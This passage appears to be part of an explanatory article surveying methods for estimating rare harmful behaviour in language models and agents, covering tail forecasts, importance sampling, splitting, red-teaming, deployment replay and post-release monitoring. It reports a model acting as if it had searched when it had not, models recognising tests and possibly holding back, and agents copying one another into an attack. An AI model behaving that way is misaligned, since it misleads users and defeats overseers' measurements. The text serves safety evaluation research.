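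The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about agents. On single questions, the extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and the log-normal forecasts by 12. When Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They also caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

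None of the simulated deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking that would take millions or billions of queries.

### When the line misses the worst cases

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, with 250 prompts for the forecast and 2,050 to check it, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

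They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the scores don't follow a straight line, the error can go either way. The most serious underestimates occur when the test set contains no example of a rare, dangerous kind of input. In one of their experiments, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps, which appear in only about 0.15% of layouts. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three with traps on average. A line fitted only to layouts without traps can't predict what the agent will do when it meets one.

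The proposed remedy is to train the agent until the forecast becomes accurate. In the grid, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training for higher reward reduced the forecast error about as much but cut the worst regret by a factor of only 2.6. The method needs a safeguard because an agent can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, training without the safeguard made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

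### Making the rare event common

Testers can also make a rare event happen more often and then correct for having done so. In *importance sampling*, they draw outputs from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and weight each harmful output by

probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as 0, estimates how often the original model gives harmful ones. If the modified model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate is 0.01%. In 500 samples, the modified model would give about 50 harmful answers, while the original would have a 5% chance of giving at least one.

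Angell and colleagues create the modified model by adding a fixed pattern to the original's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It can also miss harmful answers that the modification doesn't make more likely. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is of little use for predicting the probability for another.

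*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier studied the narrower problem of how often random inputs make a small model choose one particular token. One approach searches for inputs that lead to the token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method, QLD, splits each activation into the part that favors the token and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 real activations into a million artificial ones, some of which may lead to the rare token. In two of the paper's comparisons, the input searches had lower average losses than QLD.

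*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains how both the input search and QLD can fail. For the rarest tokens, with probabilities down to about one in a billion, the input search often finds no suitable input and estimates the probability as zero. QLD treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability.

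Parulekar and Liu instead use *multilevel splitting*, which divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Their program starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. On two of their three small models, this was more accurate than QLD when over- and underestimates counted equally, and on the third the two methods were nearly tied. QLD could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because its errors were usually overestimates. The accuracy of multilevel splitting also depends on how well a statistical approximation matches the way activations vary.

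Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models whose internals they can't see. Their program, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into prompts and keeps those whose answers are closest to the unwanted behavior. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and 30% of the final set show the behavior, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. They measured excessively long answers in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive answers in ten of them, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were assembled by a formula, and Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

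### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers who only want to know whether a failure is possible can look for it directly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) argues that standard tests of reinforcement-learning agents are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. The later attacks on KataGo, for example, exploited a weakness that years of ordinary games had hardly ever exposed.

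Companies now use language models to search for prompts that make other models fail, a practice called automated *red-teaming*. Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search favours prompts that cause failures, so the share of its prompts that make the model fail is not an estimate of how often the model fails in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates estimating the probability of a rare event from exploring what such events are like. A search can find a failure so unusual that it would never come up in practice, and can miss a common one by trying the wrong kind of input.

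Forecasts can help decide which model to use to generate attacking prompts. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one, giving each the same total budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the true difference between the two was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

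Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. If the agent is running on a real network, a search that finds a harmful action may also carry it out.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make test queries more like real ones. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes one of that model's replies, and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts of these rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

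Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give a less favorable comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did better mainly for behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, giving the more accurate forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst forecast was for the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Without those differences, they estimate, the largest error would have been a factor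 of about 2.5.

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their commands change files and other systems. If an unreleased agent could use live systems, it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar commands. When the simulator had all this information, a third model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic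 for coding at OpenAI, where the sessions came from, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave on an unfamiliar network.

### What changes in an open environment

The 3/n bound requires that the tests resemble later use. Suppose that a share s of later tasks are of kinds that never appeared in the tests. All of these might end in harm, so the upper bound on the overall rate becomes roughly

3/n + s

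If the share of new tasks, s, is 1%, even a million clean tests can't bring the upper bound on the chance of harm below 1%. An agent that explores can increase s itself, because unfamiliar actions take it into situations its testers never saw. Jones and colleagues kept test and deployment queries similar in their experiments, and they list changes in the queries, including those made by attackers who adapt to the model, as an open problem. Williams and colleagues caution that old conversations may not show what happens when a model gets substantially new abilities or tools.

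A model may behave differently on the same task if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and about the same share of replayed ones, which is a strong argument for replay. If a model holds back during tests, even many clean results only put an upper limit on how often it misbehaves when tested.

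An agent's chance of taking an action can also rise as it learns from hours of failed attempts, and a short test never reaches that point. OpenAI's replay of chat conversations regenerates only one reply at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no clear gain from simulating several turns, but agents that work for hours have far more opportunity to change their behaviour.

Shared information can also make failures occur together. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of joining an attack. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one joins is 63%, and the chance that five or more join is only about 0.4%. If they all copy one another, the chance that all 1,000 join is 0.1%. The average number of attackers is one in both cases, but when the agents copy one another, any attack involves all 1,000. The formula that Jones and colleagues use for the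 total risk multiplies the chances for separate queries, so it can't represent failures that occur together.

Testers would need to count each run of a whole group of communicating agents as one trial, so a clean test of 1,000 agents gives only one clean result. Even after 100 such clean tests, the chance of a joint failure could still be 3% each time the group runs. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed how readily agents joined the attack on Hugging Face once others had.

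### Monitoring during deployment

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure after release. Developers would track the highest elicitation probability so far and use it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. In the earlier example, the highest probability is forecast to reach 5% after about 590,000 queries. If a query with a probability of 5% turned up after only 10,000 queries, when the forecast was 0.2%, the developers would have reason to suspect that the line was wrong or that the queries had changed. They could then refit the line or pause the model before the behaviour occurred.

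This is possible for agents because a harness can ask the model for the same command many times without running any of the results. If 3 of 1,000 proposed commands would delete a customer's files, the developers can find that out without deleting any. But a person or another model has to recognise which commands are harmful, and drawing 1,000 samples at every step of a long task would take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling more only where the first results look risky, since the forecast depends only on the highest probabilities.

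Monitoring also depends on how people respond to the warnings, as the early alert at OpenAI showed.
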